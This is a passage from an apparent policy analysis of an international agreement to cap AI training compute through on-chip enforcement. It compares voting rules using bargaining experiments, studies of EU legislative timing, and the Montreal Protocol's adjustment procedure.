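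The paper presents these inputs as reasonable assumptions. U(W) is near 1 for a state content with its present position and between 2 and 10 for a state that values every additional resource equally, and the paper uses 1.5 as a value between the two. P(doom) is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper doubles this figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous and because smaller catastrophes also count.

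If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning, because U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is then below 1 and even a state certain to win gains nothing by defecting. The appendix mistakenly gives this threshold as 1/U(W).

| U(W) | Limit on P(W\|D) if P(doom) = 0.1 | Limit on P(W\|D) if P(doom) = 0.3 | P(doom) above which cooperation is always stable | The same level as printed |
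|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.89 | None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. Above that, the printed one overstates how safe cooperation is. For a state with U(W) = 3 and P(doom) = 0.4, it implies that cooperation is safe, yet a defector with a 90% chance of winning could expect a payoff of 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62. The bottom row also shows limits below one half. A state that ambitious would want to race even on equal terms, so quick detection alone would not deter it.

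The same condition applies to the decision to join, except that one side may already be ahead. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and stays out, while its rival expects 0.27. The leader would join if P(doom) were above about 0.17. Otherwise, the rival could offer concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08 to the leader. One of these could be a veto, with which the rival would give up nothing until the terms needed changing.

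The paper acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, although governments might overlook a refused inspection or repair trust after a small breach.

### Verification or enforcement

The paper prefers verification to enforcement because of how each affects P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning in the model. Prompt detection keeps this chance close to one half, whereas a secret escape from enforcement raises it. If the chance is 0.55 under verification and 0.8 after an escape from enforcement, and the limit for stability is 0.74, only the verified agreement is stable.

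Those invented figures assume that every attempt to escape succeeds. If attempts succeed with probability r, and failed attempts are detected and start a race on equal terms, the defector's chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.3r. This is below 0.74 if r is below 0.8, and below the figure for verification if r is below one sixth. Enforcement could therefore be the more stable choice if it stopped more than five in six attempts. Nobody can yet estimate r because the hardware does not exist, and a flaw shared by all the chips could suddenly raise it.

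Verification has a different weakness because it leaves states with large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use methods it had banned. In the model, the prospect of a more dangerous collapse helps deter cheating, but any collapse that did happen would be worse.

The paper makes an exception for a violation that succeeds before anyone can respond. If verification were almost immediate, such a violation would have to succeed within hours, which would be more plausible if AI progress became fast enough to turn a short lead into a decisive one. Enforcement could also be more stable if it reduced the risk of catastrophe much further, because states would then lose more safety by abandoning it.

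### Adding amendments to the model

The stability model can't be used to compare voting rules because it has only two states, so majority and unanimity both require the two to agree. The model also holds the value of cooperation at 1, as if the parties never changed the terms.

Suppose instead that E is one of five parties, and a majority passes an amendment that costs it z. E now has no reason to defect as long as

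U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1 − z.

With U(W) = 1.5, P(doom) = 0.1 and P(W|D) = 0.6, the left side is 0.81, so E will accept a loss of up to 0.19. Under a three-of-five rule, E's losses could exceed that limit through one amendment or several smaller ones, while a veto would protect it. But E could also use its veto to block a lower cap that A thinks essential. If the agreement were then worth less than 0.81 to A, and A rated its own prospects in a race as E rates its own, A would have a reason to leave.

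How much a majority can impose without losing the outvoted state also depends on what that state believes about the danger. If an accident convinces E that P(doom) is 0.3, the left side falls to 0.63 and E will tolerate a loss of up to 0.37. If E thinks the others are overreacting, it will still tolerate a loss of only up to 0.19, and it may leave over a cap that the other four consider urgent.

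## Laboratory experiments and statistical studies of unanimity and majority

In theory, a party whose signature nobody can replace will hold out for better terms. Treaties are poor evidence on whether this happens, because governments tend to reserve unanimity for the subjects that divide them most. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give similar groups the same problem and change only the voting rule.

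In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg asked groups of three Oxford students to divide £20. Each student proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal to count. The game ended if that proposal passed; otherwise the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Some sessions required two votes to pass a proposal, and others required all three. The 48 students played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

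In the standard theory of this game, the first proposal always passes. A player who rejects an offer can expect a third of the remaining 90%, so an offer of 30% or slightly more should win that player's vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, keeps about 70% and gives the third player nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both other votes and keeps about 40%.

Under majority rule, 87% of first proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since all three people agree less often than two of the three do. But individual players also became more demanding when they could block a deal. They rejected 64% of offers at the level they should accept in theory, compared with 48% under majority rule. The rule made no difference for offers above 31%.

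Miller and Vanberg suggest that players are more modest under majority rule because anyone who refuses may get nothing in the next round. Under unanimity, refusing is safer. In 22 cases a player voted against a proposal under unanimity and the group had to try again. The rejected offers averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60, and the next offers averaged 32% of £18, or £5.76. The objectors therefore gained about 16 pence on average, while their group lost £2 each time.

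These two effects would compound in a larger group. Suppose one of five governments proposes a new cap, and each of the other four will sign with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Counting the proposer's signature, the proposal passes 95% of the time if four signatures are enough and 66% of the time if all five are needed. If the power to block makes each government more demanding and lowers its probability of signing to 0.8, the proposal passes under unanimity only 41% of the time.

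The experiment is small. The statistical test treats each vote as independent, although the same 12 people met repeatedly in each session, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Few groups reached a second round, so the data provide little evidence about long deadlocks. But a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), again found more delay under unanimity. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, but unanimity added no more delay in larger groups than in smaller ones.

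Unanimity did protect the weaker players. Under majority rule, about half the proposals were equal splits at first, but in the last ten games 78% gave one player nothing, so the students learned to exclude each other. Under unanimity, nearly every proposer asked for between 31% and 40% of the £20. A cap on training compute applies to every party and can't be divided like money, but the parties could favour a majority in the same way through exemptions, access to chips and the burden of inspections.

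A single veto can also cause delay. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues that gave one member of each three-person group the power to block a majority. The veto holders received larger shares, and their groups took longer to agree.

*An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) found that groups able to choose their own rule tended to choose less restrictive ones when reaching a decision was expensive and an unwanted decision did little harm. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory of how people should choose a threshold.

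### When one player can do without a deal

If negotiations failed and an on-chip policy lapsed, locking down the chips, a country with few data centres would lose less than one whose economy depended on them. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, tested how such differences affect bargaining. They had 240 students in Bilbao bargain in groups of three over how to divide 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, talks had a one-in-three chance of breaking down, in which case each player received a fixed amount that everyone knew in advance.

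When all three players would get 20 tokens from a breakdown, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. The gap was wider when the players had different amounts to fall back on:

| Tokens each player gets if talks break down | Rule | First proposals that passed | Average final payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 95.3 |
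| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 83.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 94.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 83.4 |

In each of these games, the group received 60 tokens in total after a breakdown. If every agreement distributed all 100 tokens, the totals in the first two rows imply that about 88% of games ended in agreement under majority rule and 59% under unanimity.

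Under unanimity, the players who would have received the most without a deal got the largest shares when one was reached. Under majority rule, the others tended to leave them out because winning their votes took more tokens. The player who would have received 60 tokens without a deal averaged only 28.5.

The students had to play whichever game they were given, but a state in that position could refuse to join. If E could count on 60 without an agreement, it would not accept a voting rule that left it with 28.5 unless the others compensated it. Under majority rule, the two weaker players together received 66.2 tokens. They could have paid E 31.5 to bring it up to 60 and kept 34.7, more than the 24.6 they received under unanimity. All three would have been better off, but only if E could rely on the payment, and Maggi and Morelli warn that the winners of a vote may refuse to pay.

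Many proposals failed under unanimity mainly because players rejected unequal splits, not because the strongest players were greedy. Most of the strongest players asked for less than theory predicts. In the game where each player could fall back on 20 tokens, a division of 34, 33 and 33 passed 85% of the time, compared with 57% for 36, 32 and 32 and only 38% for 40, 30 and 30. When the players' positions differed, no division was so obviously fair, since an equal split would have left the player with 60 tokens to fall back on much worse off. States with very different AI industries would have the same difficulty agreeing on a fair cap.

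On average, players with nothing to fall back on lost substantially when they alone blocked a proposal. Governments have more time and advice than students playing for a few euros, but their voters might punish them for accepting unequal terms.

Diplomats can also talk to each other, which these players could not. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman in which communication eliminated the costly delays under unanimity. The failure rates in the table therefore don't predict how often a treaty body would fail to agree after months of negotiation. Secrecy could have the opposite effect. Miller and colleagues expect that if players' fallback payoffs were private, unanimity would encourage them to act tough to appear less dependent on a deal. Those payoffs would be partly private in an AI agreement, since each government would know much better than its rivals how long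 it could manage without its chips.

### Voting against a change without blocking it

In the bargaining experiments, every player knew what each proposal was worth. Governments voting on a new cap may instead be unsure whether it is safe, and each may have different evidence. If every party must sign, a government with mild doubts has to either hide them or block the change.

Under majority rule with veto power, each party can vote for a change, vote against it or veto it. The change passes if more parties vote for it than against it and nobody vetoes it. Suppose A, B and C support a higher cap, while D and E have mild doubts and vote against it. The increase still passes, three votes to two. If either D or E has strong evidence of danger, it can veto the increase alone. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe argue that such rules are better for everyone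 than the unanimity rules in common use, at least when voters are uncertain about a proposal's merits. The UN Security Council uses a rule of this kind, while NATO requires unanimity.

Unanimity can lead voters to approve a change despite their own evidence against it. Suppose nine people want to adopt a change only if it is good. Good and bad changes are equally likely, and each person receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, one person's vote matters only if the other eight all approve. If those eight vote according to their signals, all eight signals must have been good. Eight good signals and one bad one make the odds about 380 to 1 that the change is good, so the ninth person should approve it even if their own signal is bad. But if everyone reasons this way, the votes convey no information. In equilibrium, people with a bad signal approve the change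 77% of the time, and the group makes the wrong decision in 34% of cases.

Under majority rule with a veto, everyone can vote according to their signal and leave the veto unused. The group is then wrong only when most signals are wrong, which happens about 10% of the time.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested this in Bonn with groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar, and each player saw one ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Red stood for keeping the status quo, so only votes for red could act as vetoes. In one version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red, so a red ball was almost proof of a red jar.

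| Rule | Wrong decisions when each signal was weak | Wrong decisions when one red ball was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

With weak signals, unanimity produced three times as many mistakes as majority rule with a veto, nearly all of them rejections of good changes. Players who saw a red ball blocked the change 47% of the time, about twice as often as theory predicts. When they could vote against it without blocking it, only 2% used the veto. With decisive signals, the two rules did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Simple majority did much worse, because a player with near-proof that a change was bad could not stop the others from passing it.

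Both situations could arise in an AI agreement. Tests of a new safety method might give every government weak and conflicting evidence, which is a reason not to make every doubtful party sign. Or one government's researchers might discover a serious danger that the others had missed, which is a reason to let a single party block a higher cap. But the experiment treats a veto as protection for the status quo, and if the proposal is to lower the cap after an accident, a veto protects the riskier policy.

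The labels on the choices mattered too. Bouton and colleagues ran a version with the same three options but called a vote against the change "abstain" and a veto "red". With weak signals, players who saw a red ball used the veto 28% of the time, and the rate of wrong decisions rose to 36.3%, almost as high as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced diplomats would make this mistake.

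These players shared an aim, but rival governments may not. If E wants a high cap, it will block a lower one under either rule, so an additional way to vote against the change makes no difference. Majority rule with a veto would help most when the parties want the same thing and disagree only about the facts, such as whether a firmware repair works. Communication also narrows the gap between the rules, because players with the same aim could tell each other before voting what they had seen. Governments that weigh the two possible mistakes very differently would have less reason to be honest, and in the theory majority rule with a veto keeps its advantage in that case.

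The flexHEG check counts only consents, so it would need changing to support this rule. If three of five signatures authorised an update unless somebody had signed a veto, one party could no longer block the update by staying silent. But a chip cannot detect a message that never arrives, so an owner who wanted the higher cap could keep the veto from reaching its chips.

One solution is for the chip to require a signed answer of yes, no or veto from all five parties. It would accept an update with at least three yeses and no vetoes. Parties could then object without blocking an update, but a party that didn't answer would again block every update. The designers would have to choose between preventing anyone from suppressing a veto and preventing a silent party from blocking updates.

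### How long European laws take

The European Union offers much more data on real governments. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws, and ministers from the member states decide on them in the Council. The treaty article a proposal is based on determines whether the Council needs unanimity or a qualified majority, which for most of the Union's history was about five sevenths of the weighted votes.

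*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) examines 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995 for directives, which are laws that set goals for member states to carry out through national legislation. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were pending, and the Commission had withdrawn the rest. Golub used survival analysis, which counts a pending proposal as having lasted at least until the study ended, instead of dropping it.

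From 1974 to 1979, proposals that needed only a qualified majority took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity, even though the Luxembourg Compromise had supposedly given every government a veto in practice. For proposals made after 1979, the difference shrank to 13%, although the treaty's voting rules had not changed. Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and often disagreed with the other governments.

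Golub also found no gain in the speed of majority decisions after the Single European Act, the 1987 reform that extended majority voting, which casts doubt on Tsebelis's account of the act. The act also gave the European Parliament a second reading of many proposals, which more than doubled the time they took. A voting rule that requires fewer governments to agree may therefore save little time if the same reform adds another body whose approval matters. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it replaced vetoes with a majority vote but required each national legislature to approve the result.

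These estimates do not isolate the effect of the voting rule. The Commission chooses the treaty article for each proposal, and not at random. If the subjects that need unanimity are also the most contentious, they would take longer under any rule. The estimate of Thatcher's effect compares proposals from before and after 1979, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changed then. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, makes this objection and adds that Golub did not measure what governments wanted.

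König also objects to studying only directives. Between 1984 and 1986, ministers contested 133 regulations, which apply directly without national legislation, but only 20 directives. And the effects of three variables changed direction when Golub repeated the analysis in 2002 with a slightly larger sample.

Most of the other studies nevertheless find that majority voting is faster. Schulz and König (2000) found this in a sample of 5,183 proposals of all kinds from 1984 to 1995, by König's count. König (2007) accounted for member states' positions on proposals up to 1999 and still found that majority voting made decisions easier, although the process as a whole was slowing down. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that all four earlier survival studies had serious flaws, then found with a revised method that majority voting had sped up the most important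 laws throughout the Union's history. Häge (2012) notes this agreement but says the theories people use to explain it make no explicit predictions about how long a decision should take.

More recent evidence is less favourable to majority voting. Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union. Quantitative analysis*, examined 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019 and found that after 2004 the voting rule had no effect on how long a directive took. But a sample of adopted directives leaves out every proposal blocked by a veto. If unanimity mainly stops laws instead of slowing them, the laws that survive could pass as quickly as those decided by majority vote. Such studies also can't count the proposals that the Commission never made because it expected a veto.

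Researchers also disagree about whether adding members slows decisions. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, argue that it does, because larger groups are harder to organise. Golub found in the 1999 study that the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal had no effect, and in the 2007 study that enlargement sped decisions up. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that only the 1995 enlargement slowed the process, while the entry of ten countries in 2004 had no significant effect. This evidence does not justify assuming that adding a sixth approver to an AI agreement with five would make decisions much slower, though most new members of the Union had to accept existing law before joining.

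European governments also make hundreds of decisions together, so one that loses a vote this month may win another next month. Rival powers that voted only on a computing cap would have fewer chances to make up for a loss, and a majority might be slower to overrule one of them. The 74% saving is therefore a poor guide to what majority voting would achieve for chips.

The change after 1979 is more relevant because it suggests how much the speed of a majority rule depends on what the members want. The median time for a directive had also fallen from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978 without any change in the voting rules. Even 236 days is more than twice the three-month policy lifetime in the flexHEG example. A new cap may be a single number, far simpler than a directive, but if governments negotiated it at that pace, they would have to extend the old policy at least twice before they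 finished.

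## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments and amendments

The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, limits how much each party may produce and consume of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It now has 198 parties, nearly all of them states. Two thirds of the parties can impose tighter limits on the rest through an adjustment. European governments can also outvote each other, but they share a parliament, a court and a budget, and the protocol's parties share much less. Environmental treaties usually either let a commission make rules that states can opt out of or wait for each state to ratify a change, whereas an adjustment binds every party without ratification or a right to opt out. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that so few people have written about the power to make adjustments.

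### Two ways to change the terms

The protocol gives each controlled chemical a schedule of cuts and an ozone-depleting potential, a number for how much damage a kilogram does. A party multiplies the amount of each chemical by its potential and adds up the results, so the limits apply to harm and not to weight. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust both the potentials and the schedules. The procedure has four steps, according to the treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), published by the UN office that serves the treaty:

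1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to agree by consensus, on the basis of regular scientific assessments.
3. If that fails, they may adopt the adjustment as a last resort by a two-thirds vote, with an extra condition that changed in 1990.
4. The UN, which keeps the treaty, notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds them all, including any that voted against it, unless the decision sets another date.

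Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which the parties can also adopt by a two-thirds vote, but it binds only those that ratify it. The original 1987 text separated the two procedures less clearly. It said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two thirds of the parties had voted for it, which could be read as making ratification unnecessary. The parties deleted that sentence in 1990. A majority could still tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled, but each government kept the right to decide for itself about new ones.

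An adjustment to controls added by an amendment therefore binds only the parties that have ratified that amendment. A party that had not ratified the amendment controlling methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, had no methyl bromide schedule for a majority to adjust. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 expanded what the parties can adjust. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly affect ozone but strongly warm the climate, and let the parties adjust the chemicals' global warming potentials, according to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat.

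The two-thirds share applies only to parties that attend and vote yes or no. A meeting can take decisions once two thirds of the parties are present, which is 132 of 198. If exactly 132 attended and all of them voted, 88 votes could bind all parties, provided they also met the extra condition. Abstentions would lower the number further. A chip that requires four of five signatures still needs four when a signer abstains. To copy the protocol's rule, the chip would need to accept signed abstentions and reduce the required number accordingly.

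### From consumption to a double majority

In the 1987 text, the parties voting for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Parties that together consumed more than half could therefore block any adjustment. Developing countries consumed little, so this condition gave them almost no influence. China and India had not joined the protocol.

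At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties replaced the condition with a double majority, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). The two thirds must now include a majority of the voting developing countries and a majority of the other voting parties. Only developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the chemicals on the original list count as part of the first group. The same package gave these countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay their costs. China and India joined within two years.

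Developing countries gained a collective veto that did not depend on how much they consumed. The largest consumers lost influence individually, and DeSombre notes that the change made it easier to act without some important states. But as a group, the industrial countries gained a veto that they would keep as they cut consumption. As an invented example, suppose they consume 85 units and developing countries consume 15. If the industrial countries cut their consumption to a quarter and developing countries stay level, the developing countries' share of total consumption rises from 15% to 41%. If the industrial countries then stop completely, it reaches 100%. Industrial countries did have to cut their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to a quarter by 1994 and to zero by 1996. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, so they would soon have controlled every vote under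 the old condition.

Weighting votes by computing power in an AI agreement would have the same defect. A party would lose votes by giving up chips and gain them by building data centres faster than the others.

Which group a double majority protects depends on the numbers. Let *d* be the share of all votes that belong to developing countries. If a proposal has two thirds of all votes, then even if every other party supports it, the developing countries must have supplied at least

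2/3 − (1 − *d*) = *d* − 1/3.

When a group makes up more than two thirds of the parties voting, a proposal cannot reach two thirds overall without the votes of most of that group, so requiring a separate majority within the group gives it no additional protection. Developing countries now make up roughly three quarters of the parties. If 150 developing countries and 50 others all vote, a proposal needs 134 votes, at least 84 of which must come from developing countries. The rule requiring separate majorities once gave developing countries a voice, but it now mainly protects the industrial minority, because 25 industrial countries can block a proposal that the other 175 parties support.

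### A cut that happens unless enough parties stop it

The 1987 text also included an example of terms that are harder to loosen than to tighten. It scheduled a cut in CFCs to half of their 1986 level from July 1998. The cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, voted to cancel it. An ordinary adjustment needed support from parties representing only half of total consumption. States with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore protect the planned cut, while blocking a further cut took states with more than half.

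The parties never tested this clause because they replaced the schedule with steeper cuts in 1990 and again in 1992, long before the date arrived. But it solves a problem that consensus rules create in the draft AI agreements, where a state can get looser limits by refusing to update them. To keep pace with the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, an AI agreement could start with a schedule that lowers a cap of 10²⁶ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, unless four of five parties sign to stop it. The chips would need only a trustworthy clock and a list of dates. E, the least worried of the five parties in the earlier examples, could not block a step by staying silent. It would have to object before the agreement began, when the others still needed its signature.

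Such a schedule relies on a forecast. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the cap would become stricter than the parties intended, and two cautious parties could block a correction.

### How long the changes took

Between 1990 and 2018, the parties adopted adjustments seven times and amendments five times. At four meetings, they adopted both on the same day.

| Meeting and date of adoption | Adjustments in force | Lag in months | Amendment in force | Lag in months |
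|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8.2 | 10 August 1992 | 25.4 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | 23 September 1993 | 9.9 | 14 June 1994 | 18.6 |
| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8.0 | None adopted | – |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 | 8.5 | 10 November 1999 | 25.8 |
| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 7.8 | 25 February 2002 | 26.8 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | About 8 | None adopted | – |
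| Kigali, 15 October 2016 | None adopted | – | 1 January 2019 | 26.5 |
| Quito, 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 7.4 | None adopted | – |

Official documents differ by a day on when two of the adjustments took effect. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives 22 September for the Copenhagen adjustments, and a copy of the UN's notice gives 5 June for the 1997 adjustments. The 1995 adjustments to the methyl bromide schedule took effect later than the others from that year, on 1 January 1997.

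At the four meetings that adopted both adjustments and amendments, the adjustments took an average of 8.6 months to enter into force and the amendments took an average of 24. The treaty's waiting period accounts for six of the 8.6 months, and the rest is mostly the time before the UN sent its notice. Sending the notice took about two months in 1995, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), and six weeks in 2018.

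For most countries the difference was much larger than these averages suggest. An adjustment binds every party on the date in the table, whereas an amendment usually enters into force after only twenty ratifications and then binds only the states that have ratified it. By the end of July 1993, three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment. By September 1999, according to DeSombre, 136 of the protocol's 170 parties had ratified the London Amendment, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment and 24 the Montreal Amendment of 1997. It took until about 2014 for every party to ratify all four older amendments, which was 24 years after London and 15 after Beijing.

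Not every party has ratified the Kigali Amendment yet. In November 2026, ten years after its adoption, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the count at 176 of 198 parties, or 88.9%. Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not ratified. The count had been 169 a year earlier, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025).

The dates are an imperfect guide to how quickly each procedure works. The Kigali Amendment had its twenty ratifications more than a year before it entered into force, because its text set 1 January 2019 as the earliest date. Amendments also tended to cover more difficult matters, such as new chemicals, trade bans and the fund, so governments might have been slower to put them into effect under any procedure. Measures can also become binding months before they first apply. The methyl bromide cuts that the parties adopted in September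 1997 became binding in June 1998 and first applied in January 1999.

The lags also exclude the time before adoption. A proposed adjustment must circulate for six months first, so even the fastest adjustment in the table took more than 13 months from formal proposal to binding rule. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 3.4 in that time. An AI agreement that copied Article 2(9) without shortening its periods would need a separate procedure for emergencies.

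### The vote that the parties have not needed

The parties appear to have adopted all seven sets of adjustments by consensus. The UN's notices of the 1995, 1997 and 2018 adjustments report their adoption but give no vote count, and neither does the 2018 decision. A missing count is weaker evidence of consensus than minutes recording that nobody objected, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone has ever called the vote allowed as a last resort.

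The option to vote could still have influenced what happened. A government that knows it can be outvoted may accept a compromise that it would refuse if it had a veto, so no vote is needed. Miller and Vanberg's experiment and Golub's figures for European laws in the 1970s both fit this explanation.

The protocol's history makes it hard to tell how much the threat of a vote contributed. Consensus may have come easily because the limits were becoming cheap to meet. The parties also adopted amendments by consensus, even though outvoting a government on an amendment achieves little, since it can decline to ratify. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts that the parties needed seven years of negotiations to agree on Kigali, but that amendment covered a new class of chemicals, so the delay cannot be attributed to the procedure alone.

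Recent meetings suggest that the threat of a vote is weak when the parties are reluctant to hold one. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on most matters of substance. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties nevertheless failed to agree on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations and on measures to strengthen the treaty's institutions, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted no decision on either. Nobody forced a vote. The report doesn't give the number of objectors, so the proposals might have lost a vote too.

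A majority has good reasons to avoid calling a vote, because an outvoted government can report its data late, enforce the new limit weakly or, after its first four years under the controls, leave on a year's notice. Enforcement through chips would remove some of these options. The majority would then risk less by calling a vote, and states in the minority would have more reason to take that possibility seriously. A voting rule that has produced decades of consensus under the Protocol might therefore lead to actual votes in an agreement enforced by hardware.

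### What binds in a national court

The difference between an adjustment and other decisions of the parties mattered in a US lawsuit over methyl bromide. The 1997 adjustments required industrial countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for amounts the parties permitted for critical uses. The parties later decided how much the United States could have for 2005, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a rule to distribute it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the rule violated the parties' decisions by allowing too much new production while companies still held stocks.

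In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against NRDC, holding that the parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. The court thought that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because either Congress would have given an international body the power to make American law or the parties could have changed the treaty without the Senate's consent. It treated the critical-use clause as an agreement to reach further agreements. If a country failed to honour one of those, the other governments could raise it in negotiations.

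An adjustment has a stronger legal basis than a decision on critical uses. It changes the treaty's own schedules, and Article 2(9), which the Senate approved with the rest of the protocol, expressly makes it binding on all parties. Congress has also defined the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments. The decisions on critical uses had no comparable clause to support them. The court did not have to decide whether an American judge would enforce an adjustment that the United States had voted against. Its concern about giving foreigners law-making power would apply there too, although advance approval by both the Senate and Congress would be a good answer.

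In a chip agreement, a vote to lower the cap would resemble an adjustment, and permission for one hospital consortium to exceed it would resemble a critical-use decision. Under an ordinary treaty, the ruling would leave the American government free to depart from such a decision at home, though this would cause a dispute with its partners. Chips would enforce the decision regardless of its status in American law. A court might be able to order its own government not to sign an update, but under a four-of-five rule, the other four signatures would be enough.

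Legislatures would therefore have to decide whether to accept future adjustments before their countries joined. The Clean Air Act is one model, in which the legislature accepts them in advance. Lawmakers might insist on limits, such as a range within which other governments may move the cap. Article 2(9) has no such range, and the parties have used it to reduce production and consumption limits to zero.

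### Why tightening was affordable

DeSombre writes that many of the most dramatic changes to the schedules came through adjustments. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and two rounds of adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. In 1995 the parties set 2010 as the end date for methyl bromide in industrial countries, and in 1997 they moved it up to 2005. The 2007 adjustments sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs.

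This is good evidence that sovereign states can accept a procedure that lets a majority impose severe cuts, but weaker evidence that they would do so when the cuts are costly. Some of the largest producers of the harmful chemicals also invented the replacements. DuPont, the major American manufacturer, supported international controls during the original negotiations, partly because it faced stricter rules at home than its foreign competitors did. DeSombre adds that the change cost far less than many had predicted.

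A new refrigerant made the CFC limits easier to accept and left the ozone layer safer. An AI company has no comparable substitute for a large training run. Smaller models can do some of the work, but they won't give a government the lead it wants over a rival. The closest substitute is a better algorithm that reaches the same ability with less computation. It would make a computing cap easier to accept because companies could stay under the cap and still create the danger it was meant to prevent.

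The protocol could also spread the remaining costs. Its Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying, and in November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier contributions. A developing country that can't comply because the money or technology has not arrived can tell the secretariat, and the others can't start proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the matter. A chip that refuses every run above the cap would make no such allowance, though the parties could design one, for instance by letting a party postpone a stricter cap while it waits for promised access to computing. But a fund would not easily compensate a government for giving up a military or economic lead.

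The protocol's pressure on outsiders may carry over better to an AI agreement. Parties may not trade controlled chemicals with non-parties, and since 1990 a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. The ban exempts a state that complies anyway and supplies data to prove it. Governments that delayed ratifying an amendment could therefore lose their supply of the chemicals it controlled. Since few companies can make advanced AI chips, members of an AI agreement could apply similar pressure if the states that host those companies had joined. The pressure would be weakest against a state with its own chip factories.

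### What persuades the parties

An adjustment must rest on assessments by the protocol's expert panels. A majority therefore needs supporting findings as well as votes, a requirement that a signature check alone would not impose. An AI agreement could require its own expert panel to sign an update before governments did. The panel could then block an update by losing its key or refusing to sign, unless the governments could overrule it.

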